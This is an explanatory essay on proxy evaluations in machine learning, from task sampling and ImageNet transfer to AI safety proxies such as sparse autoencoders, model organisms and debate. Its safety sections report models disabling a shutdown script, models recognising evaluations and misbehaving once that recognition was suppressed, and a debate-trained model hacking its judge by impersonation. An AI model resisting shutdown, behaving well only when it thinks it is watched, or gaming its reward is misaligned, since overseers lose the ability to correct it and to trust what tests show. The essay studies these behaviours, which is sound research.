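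If the task is a random factor, extra seeds cannot replace extra tasks. Suppose a method's gain across tasks has a mean of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 2 points. Estimating that mean with a standard error of 0.25 takes 64 tasks. Running more seeds on each task reduces the noise in that task's result but not the variation between tasks.

Matteucci and Neumann define external validity as the probability that two independent replications of a study, of the same size and with freshly drawn tasks, give results within a chosen tolerance of each other. This is narrower than the usual meaning, but researchers can calculate it. It also applies to results that are not simple averages, such as rankings.

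The distance between two sets of results depends on a similarity score for pairs of tasks, which is 1 if the two tasks have identical results. For rankings of methods, one choice is e^(−u), where u is the share of pairs of methods that are ordered differently in the two tasks. The squared distance is the average similarity within one set, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.

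Let k be the average similarity of two tasks drawn at random. For two replications with n tasks each, the expected squared distance is 2(1 − k)/n. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds a tolerance ε² is at most that value divided by ε². If the researcher wants the replications to agree with probability α, the number of tasks needed, n\*, therefore satisfies

n\* ≤ 2(1 − k) / ((1 − α) × ε²)

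With k = 0.7, α = 0.95 and ε² = 0.2, the bound is 2 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 60 tasks. A similarity of k = 0.7 means that two tasks typically order a little over a third of the pairs of methods differently. The tolerance ε² = 0.2 is the squared distance between two single rankings that order roughly a tenth of the pairs differently.

Matteucci and Neumann call this bound "rather loose" because Markov's inequality allows for the worst case. They get a tighter one by repeatedly drawing subsets of results from a small preliminary study and estimating the distance that 95% of replications would stay within. This distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. If it is 0.6 with 10 tasks, reaching the tolerance of √0.2 takes about 10 × 0.36/0.2 = 18 tasks.

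They tried this on an existing comparison of 32 encoders, which turn categories such as colours or place names into numbers that a model can use. They added datasets ten at a time for one combination of model, tuning and metric. With 20 datasets, they estimated that 13 were enough, and with 30 and 40 the estimate was 12. Using all 40 datasets, they estimated that two replications with 13 datasets each would agree with a probability of 0.975, slightly above their goal of 0.95.

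The number of datasets needed depends on the question. Someone who only wants to know whether the same encoder always wins needs a similarity score that ignores the rest of the ranking, and using that score changes the number. Rankings can also agree for trivial reasons. When Matteucci and Neumann analysed results from BIG-bench, some groups of tasks gave almost perfect agreement at any size. This can happen when most models fail most tasks and so tie.

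### Hand-picked benchmarks are not a random sample

The formula for n\* requires tasks drawn at random from a defined population. Herrmann and colleagues noted that real datasets lack such a population, and Elangovan and colleagues make the same point about GLUE, a widely used set of language tasks. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers state which population the patients are meant to represent before recruiting any.

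Researchers choose datasets because they are public, popular, a convenient size or likely to show a method at its best. A set of datasets can therefore look varied even though they share a source. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, examined a standard suite of 12 image datasets covering subjects such as food, birds and cars. All 12 came from the web, often from keyword searches on sites such as Flickr. A method that suits web photographs could outperform others on all 12, which would be very little evidence that it would do so on medical scans.

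Drawing tasks at random from such a collection doesn't ensure that results transfer to tasks outside it. Matteucci and Neumann note that their estimates apply only to the pool of tasks that the study drew from, and that extending them to new tasks requires a pool that represents the population of interest. With sixty tasks from an unrepresentative pool, two replications can agree perfectly and both be misleading.

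A better way to choose tasks is to write down the intended population first, list the available tasks that belong to it, and draw from that list at random. The paper should also say which kinds of task are missing, since the list will never be complete. If several datasets come from one source, drawing a source first and then one dataset from it keeps the largest source from dominating the result.

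### Image classifiers that kept their order

ImageNet gives the best evidence on how well model rankings transfer, because researchers have used it to develop image classifiers since the early 2010s. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a test in which other researchers followed ImageNet's original procedure to collect new evaluation images. Existing models were 11 to 14% less accurate on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed.

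Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much larger change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but designed it to differ in most other ways. ImageNet's classes overlap a great deal and include 147 kinds of dog, whereas ImageNot's are deliberately arbitrary and unrelated. People checked ImageNet's labels, but ImageNot's came from automatically matching web captions to class names, so many are wrong. A classifier could tell which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

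They then trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to recent designs. Because they knew how the models ranked on ImageNet, they could have unconsciously kept tuning each one until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they tuned the same few hyperparameters for every model, gave each the same budget, and widened the search only if a model failed to train.

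The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best model, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine, accuracy relative to AlexNet was nearly the same on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

Nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot. Two unrelated rankings would match by chance only once in 362,880 times, so the order clearly carried over. The evidence is weaker for small improvements, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose architectures that were major steps forward, and they caution that models with similar accuracy have overlapping error bars. The result also concerns relative rather than absolute gains. The best model beat AlexNet by 28 percentage points on ImageNet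 but only by about 20 on ImageNot, so someone deciding whether a new architecture was worth its extra computing on ImageNot would need the second figure.

Changing the metric can also shrink one model's gain over another without changing their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that model rankings on ImageNet are largely consistent across metrics, but the gaps between models narrowed when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

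### Gains that disappeared on practical datasets

Fang and colleagues tested whether models that do better on ImageNet also do better on images that people collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-pretrained models, whose ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%, on six such datasets. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and schedule extensively for each. The table shows the slope of a line fitted to the models above 70% on ImageNet.

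| Dataset | Extra points for each 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera traps | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Eye disease in diabetics | 0.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.0 |

On four of the six datasets, a much better ImageNet model brought little or no improvement. The fits are loose, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.44, so even the slopes for proteins and camera traps are uncertain.

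Even if progress on ImageNet does transfer, a better ImageNet model may score no higher on another dataset because that dataset leaves little room for improvement. On MNIST, for example, a mediocre ImageNet model already gets 99%. To rule out such a ceiling, Fang and colleagues chose four datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts public competitions, where many teams had already worked hard on the problem. On the eye-disease images, the winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors. Stronger changes to the colour and shape of the training images added 0.03 to a model's score. With those changes, larger images and extra data, the 50-layer and 152-layer versions of a network called ResNet scored 0.896 and 0.890. The deeper version is more accurate on ImageNet but scored no higher here, although the winning entry and the 0.03 gain show that better scores were possible.

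### Why the image studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of models compared. When Fang and colleagues included the oldest models, ImageNet accuracy appeared to strongly predict accuracy on their datasets too. The trend weakened when they dropped models below 70% ImageNet accuracy, because very poor models inflate the trend, just as they inflate a rank correlation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the recent architectures also kept their order on ImageNot.

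Salaudeen and Hardt also trained their models from scratch, while Fang and colleagues started from models pretrained on ImageNet. Other evidence suggests this difference is not the reason either. Tuggener and colleagues (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 randomly sampled convolutional networks from scratch on several datasets, including images of power lines and of insects. Networks that did well on ImageNet did not always do well on the other datasets. According to Fang and colleagues, the correlation in that study was higher when the networks started from ImageNet pretraining.

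The 500 networks were random designs, whereas ImageNot's nine were well-known, successful ones. Choosing between two variants of a network is more like comparing the random designs, whose performance differences are smaller and more likely to depend on the dataset.

Differences between the datasets probably matter most for whether architecture rankings transfer. ImageNot, the dataset that Salaudeen and Hardt built, has different subjects and worse labels than ImageNet, but it has the same size and number of classes, and its images also come from the web. The practical datasets have between 2 and 28 classes and about 3,000 to 46,000 training images, many of them from specialised equipment. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that little may be special about ImageNet as a benchmark other than its scale and diversity. They also cite earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to small,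 older datasets when models were trained from scratch. If scale and diversity are what matter, ImageNot differs from ImageNet mostly in ways that don't affect which architecture is better. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the studies differ in many ways at once and no experiment has varied size, number of classes and image source separately.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and the kind of question

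Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its early successes were largely in mathematics, and many people came to expect it to help with any task that needs reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 with a total of 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and asking for the answer directly.

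Writing out the steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all three, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9. In all the other categories combined, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues do not count this smaller gain as a success, because writing out the steps takes more computation than answering directly. A fair comparison would let the direct method use the same amount, for example by combining answers to several prompts.

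Weighting these averages by the mix of questions in a new application gives a forecast of its gain. The average gain is 11.4 points on mathematical, symbolic and logical questions and 0.7 on the rest. The forecast is therefore about 6 points for an exam with half its questions in the first group, and about 1.2 points for a help desk with 5%. These forecasts are rough because the averages combine many models and datasets.

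Published comparisons may also favour tasks on which the technique looked good, so Sprague and colleagues ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on a set of school word problems but little or no difference on commonsense and reading questions. On 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, two large collections of exam questions that include mathematics.

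Sprague and colleagues split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the gain from having the model write out its steps came from the group with an equals sign. This is good evidence about where the technique helps, but the grouping is poorly suited to forecasting. A model that writes out its steps is more likely to write an equals sign, so the technique partly determines which group a question falls into. Sorting new questions by their wording alone would be a better way to predict the gain.

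They also looked for the mechanism by separating planning from execution. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. It then answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to a program that computed the answer. Working through the steps helped much more than just having a plan, and the external program was better still in most settings. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which explains why it adds little to questions with nothing to compute.

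The explanation has exceptions, since ten of the 14 models did significantly better on StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that need several steps but little calculation. The explanation also covers only prompting, with models available in 2024. Training a model to reason at length is a different method, so its gains on informal questions must be measured separately.

### Architectures tuned to one task

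Chain-of-thought prompting is a general technique, but its benefits turned out to be concentrated in some tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, instead fitted the transformer itself to a single task. A transformer applies fixed curves, called activation functions, to the numbers passing through it, and without them it would be little more than a linear model. They let training reshape these curves for one task, using data not used to train the other parameters. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch on the same task and on others.

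The experiments used eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers or checking whether parentheses balance, and every result was averaged over six seeds. The tuned architectures were far better than the standard transformer on their own tasks, learning two to three times as fast on addition and nested arithmetic. Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, and those that did were mostly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the tuned architectures did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for.

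Teney and colleagues then repeated the procedure with text and computer code. On a set of children's stories, the tuned architecture predicted words more accurately at 11 of 12 model sizes, by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. These small gains transferred much better than those in the earlier experiment, both between kinds of English text and, to some extent, between English and code.

The researchers think the results on algorithmic tasks explain why so many proposed components never spread beyond toy problems. That would also fit the audit by Narang and colleagues, which found that most changes to the transformer brought no meaningful benefit. A large gain on the one narrow task a method was designed for may be a sign of specialisation, and a reader should expect less of it to transfer than of a smaller gain on varied data. The results also complicate the argument, raised in connection with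 the no-free-lunch theorem, that one architecture can suit nearly all real data. The standard transformer seems close to a good compromise for language, but it is far from the best choice for arithmetic.

The models in these experiments were tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between architectures may vanish with more data. They compared architectures on the algorithmic tasks after a fixed number of training steps, so some of the poor scores may reflect slow learning rather than lower final accuracy. They also tuned each architecture to one task at a time. Tuning to several tasks at once, which they suggest as a next step, might produce curves that help with all of them. A fair test of such an architecture would use a kind of task left out of the tuning.

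## Proxies in AI safety research, where the target does not yet exist

A developer who doubts that Muon works at a trillion parameters can test it by training a model of that size. Much AI safety research can't be tested this way because its claims are about systems nobody has built, such as an AI far more capable than the people supervising it. Researchers can still check that a method improved results on the proxy and that the method itself caused the improvement. But they can only argue about whether the same cause will operate in a future system and whether other effects will outweigh it there.

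Safety research faces a harder version of the extrapolator's circle. The researchers who chose between rats and mice could at least study how people process aflatoxin, but safety researchers cannot yet study their target. They can study today's most capable models and assume that future ones will be similar, or they can build an artificial case with the feature that worries them. Both approaches have produced misleading proxies.

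### Would success change your mind?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a procedure for choosing proxies. Researchers first name the goal they care about, which the team calls the North Star. They then pick a proxy task, an objective task on current models that gives measurable feedback. Finally, they ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

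Passing any proxy test is convincing only if bad methods seldom pass it. The team gives the example of a bad lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Nobody can measure how often methods that would fail on a future system pass a proxy task today, but researchers who try to estimate it have to spell out how a bad method could pass. In one recommended test, some researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden goal and others, who don't know the goal, try to discover it. When researchers ran it, the second group could search a dataset that contained some obviously suspicious fine-tuning documents, so some of their solutions amounted to sophisticated text search. It's unclear whether those solutions would work on a model that had picked up a hidden goal in ordinary training.

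A proxy task can also test a single prediction. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. If so, it should comply once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, and it always did. Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

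### A year of better reconstruction scores

The team's procedure partly reflects its experience with sparse autoencoders. When a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite this list as a combination of a few concepts:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction meant to represent one concept, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping most z values at zero. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check against, so researchers compared autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed x at a given level of sparsity.

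The team spent much of 2024 on this research and found designs with lower reconstruction error. But they didn't know what a lower error meant, or how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team then tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user intends harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, but the test set used different ones.

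The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the original activations, and it was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder concept couldn't fit even the training prompts. One that used about 20 concepts could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which also did worse than the baseline. The reconstruction had apparently lost information about harmful intent, although researchers had been working to make reconstruction more accurate.

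One failed task doesn't show that autoencoders are useless, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a distinct concept. But other groups had also reported disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines could match autoencoders even at tasks that had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The DeepMind team cut back its autoencoder research, but still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

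Reconstruction scores can also favour the wrong design. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for autoencoders, found that the Matryoshka design separated concepts much better than others despite slightly worse reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known concepts. One design accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a fairly strong result, but it recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the concepts.

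Better proxies need checking too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench tests and found that two shouldn't be used to compare autoencoders. One of these, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the concepts that matter most to one classifier and checks whether this harms that classifier more than related ones. At one common setting, its average score was 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores had to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart. With 500 concepts removed, scores on both faulty tests fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

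Chanin also compared how different tests ranked the same autoencoders. The average rank correlation was 0.44 when the autoencoders were very different and 0.08 when they were variants of one design. Researchers usually compare variants, so the tests agreed least on the comparisons they are most often used for. Reconstruction error was the most stable measure in the audit and the best at telling autoencoders apart, which shows that a precise measurement may not measure what matters.

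### A test that the model recognised

A language model, unlike an optimizer, can behave differently because someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios in which a model acts as a company's AI agent and can do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that it might be in a test.

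Anthropic's researchers then tried to suppress this recognition. In one version, they recorded the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those on "The following is a real scenario". The difference is a direction that roughly represents "fictional", and they pushed the activations the opposite way while the model worked. They tried 14 directions in all, ten of them from a sparse autoencoder.

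Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8 to 9% of scenarios, and most directions gave rates of 1 to 5% or zero. Ten randomly chosen autoencoder directions produced no misbehaviour, so the increase did not come merely from disturbing the model.

The Google DeepMind team describes this as misalignment that had appeared to be 0% and turned out to be roughly 8%. Anthropic's account is more cautious, and caution is justified. The 8 to 9% is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers chose the strength of the push partly to maximise visible effects, so the figure is probably inflated (the winner's curse). With 100 scenarios, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, a range too wide to show whether the new model was better than Claude Sonnet 4.

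The effect also varied by scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, far below the older model's rate of over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

Even the suppressed rate is a proxy for how the model would behave in a real situation. It may be too low, because the model may still have recognised some tests without mentioning them, or too high, because the push may have impaired the model's reasoning or directly weakened its ethical behaviour. The researchers could not completely rule out a direct effect on ethical behaviour, though the sentences they used to find the "fictional" direction don't mention good or bad conduct. The 100 scenarios also closely resembled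 ones Anthropic had used in training, which alone could make the model look safer on them than elsewhere, much as a classifier looks better on images it was trained on.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same difficulty. It could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to recognising the tests (Fortune, 2025). For a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison quotes its explanation that the tests were variants of only three scenarios, all of which the model had often recognised. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators also report how often the model recognised the test.

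### What a model organism can show

Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a fault, such as a false belief or a tendency to give harmful advice, so that they can study the fault without waiting for a dangerous model to appear. Such a model is called a *model organism*. It can show that a certain kind of training can produce a certain fault. Researchers can also use it to test a detection method, because they know what the method should find. It can't show how often the fault arises in ordinary training, or that a natural version would work the same way internally.

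The second limitation turned out to be serious. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some had become generally misaligned after training on bad advice, some had been trained to keep a word secret, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

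The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. Scaling up the difference and adding it to the activations made the model write in the style of that data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with cake-baking instructions.

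An AI agent with this information, allowed five questions to the models, identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without it, allowed 50 questions, did so for 39%. Chat-tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace. A method that finds the planted fault in every organism may therefore be detecting the narrow fine-tuning rather than the fault itself, and it might miss a fault that arose in ordinary training.

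Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing "cakes", whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Fine-tuning had changed the third model so much that its result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

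Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agents usually failed to identify the subject. But one small model also learned the false facts less well. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the fault, and they warn that other artefacts may remain. A useful control is to run the detection method on a model with equally narrow but harmless fine-tuning. If the method flags that model too, it is responding to something other than the fault.

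### Debate, from digits to human judges

Debate is a proposed way for a judge to supervise AI systems that know or understand more than the judge does. Two AIs argue before the judge, and each is rewarded for convincing it. Supporters expect lies to be harder to defend than the truth, because the opponent can expose them. Researchers have tested this idea since 2018 on tasks that have come steadily closer to the real goal.

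Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, first tested debate on MNIST. Two programs see a handwritten digit that is hidden from the judge. One claims the correct label and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time. The judge is a classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it chooses the label that better fits the revealed pixels. The table shows how often the judge was right.

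| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The test in the last column is demanding because the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies. It supports the claim that debate can help a limited judge reach the truth in at least one setting. But the players couldn't lie about a pixel, and they searched for their best moves with full access to the judge. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only nonzero pixels. This meant an honest player couldn't refute an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

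Irving and colleagues were open about their main substitution. They wanted to study debaters that think better than the judge, but no such systems existed for most tasks, so they used debaters that know more than the judge. They also acknowledged that a reader could accept that debate works for simple image questions and still doubt that it works for complex moral ones.

In early reading-comprehension studies, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that debate did help on questions from the same collection. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists the differences that might explain this. In the 2023 study, the judges couldn't read the text at all, could question the debaters, and decided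 when the debate ended.

In these experiments, as in the digit game, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that part of the gain came from debaters finding the right passage. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this AI had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge with a less misleading adviser might have done better, so this baseline may have exaggerated the benefit of debate, as an under-tuned AdamW exaggerated the benefit of new optimizers.

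A 2024 study of mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, found smaller gains from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps in such cases. A strong model proposes its own answer, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The baseline has no critic, and no model has to defend an answer it did not choose. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score, which averages how well the judge identified right and wrong answers.

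| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

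The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but debate helped only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a clear gain, neither condition held. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Still, the two conditions are more useful than an average gain, because someone considering debate for a new task can check them in advance.

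Those experiments used finished models, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy later declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held. The peak was 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, or about 45%.

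The result depended on a word limit, a detail that a smaller study could easily have missed. In early runs without the limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless researchers restrict them. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, which may partly explain why hacking was slower. The judge and the trained model were similar systems, and the researchers acknowledge that a person judging a superhuman AI may face different failures. They add that developers might use each generation of models to judge the next, which their setting matches more closely.

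The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people as judges and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

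The gain for human judges is encouraging but modest. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had watched a debate answered a related question more accurately. They describe the benefit as transferring, but the rise in accuracy from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

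The size of the gain on digits did not carry over to other applications, and there was little reason to expect it to. Across the experiments, whether debate helped depended on conditions such as hidden evidence, a critic that is better than the judge, a judge that checks claims, and limits on the players. Debaters far more capable than a human judge should easily meet the condition on the critic, but it is unclear whether the judge could still check what the critic says.

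### Toy models or frontier models?

Safety researchers disagree about which proxies deserve most of their effort. One argument for small proxies is that they isolate causes with little compute. Another, from *Omniscaling to MNIST*, is that a good idea should work at every scale. Research on sparse autoencoders offers a third. Researchers know the true concepts only in an artificial system, so only there could they see that an autoencoder with a respectable reconstruction score had found 3 of the 3,200.

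The Google DeepMind team prefers to start with models near the frontier. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and it thinks toy models, tiny language models and model organisms are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying their quirks. The team is still open to using them, but wants a more convincing link to the real goal before working on one. It accepts that its approach would be less attractive if future AI turned out to be very different, but says the same is true of nearly all experimental safety research.

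A commenter on the team's proposal took the opposite view and argued that model organisms could be the better guide, because future systems will probably be aware of their situation and may be scheming, while today's models mostly are not. The commenter gave the example of prefilling, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's reply, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on some current models, but a more capable one might recognize the technique. Researchers could use an organism that recognizes prefilling to test whether other methods work better.

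One respondent defended using real models for open-ended exploration but accepted model organisms built to test one specific phenomenon. The commenter largely agreed but still wanted more research on how to use model organisms. The worry about prefilling seems reasonable, since Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly vulnerable to prefilled replies intended to elicit harmful content.

Some critics reject the focus on proxy tasks altogether. One safety researcher argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their work. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that curiosity also drove the development of the technology now causing concern. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. But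 it thinks too many researchers already prefer such work, and suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran the experiments on test recognition, finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, according to the DeepMind team. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this description, because the researchers first noticed that representations of fake or fictional content were growing stronger during training and only then measured how those representations affected behaviour.

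Another critic thinks that proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take extra effort because they work with a model's internals, yet researchers judge them against simpler methods that ignore the internals. The critic expects the surviving projects to be those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The team answers that a proxy task can measure understanding, as when the task was to predict how Gemini would respond to a clearer instruction. This answer works for explanations, because people can test an explanation's predictions without having to beat another method. It is weaker for projects that produce neither a testable prediction nor a better tool, which are the projects the critic fears losing.

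## Deciding whether a contribution is useful

A good result on a small proxy raises three decisions: whether to publish it, whether to pay for a larger test, and whether to use the method in a real system. A paper needs enough evidence to support exactly what it claims, because claims that go beyond the evidence mislead readers. A larger test can be worth running even if the method will probably fail, because the team risks only the cost of the test. A company that adopts a bad method may have to keep using it for years, so it needs evidence from the target, including any costs that the small experiment left out.

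### What journals and conferences ask for

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the simplest standard. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. If the evidence falls short of a claim, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claim. A paper that tests an optimizer only on digit classifiers could therefore qualify if it makes claims only about digit classifiers and some readers would learn something from it.

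TMLR's reviewers may not reject a paper because its method is not new or does not beat the best published score. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should generally assume that someone would. A class report that re-runs a published experiment would probably still not qualify, but a systematic study of when a published method works could. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* also rule out bold claims without evidence and re-implementations of ideas that others have already reproduced.

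NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, asked authors to label each paper submitted to its 2026 main track as general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. Reviewers use the same form for all five types but interpret its criteria differently for each.

A use-inspired paper addresses a need that people outside the research community already have. It can use unusual datasets if they suit that need. It should compare its method with whatever those people use now, including methods without machine learning, and explain why its design choices worked or failed. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a paper on imitating a global climate model that compares its system with both machine learning and physics-based models on a single, well-chosen dataset.

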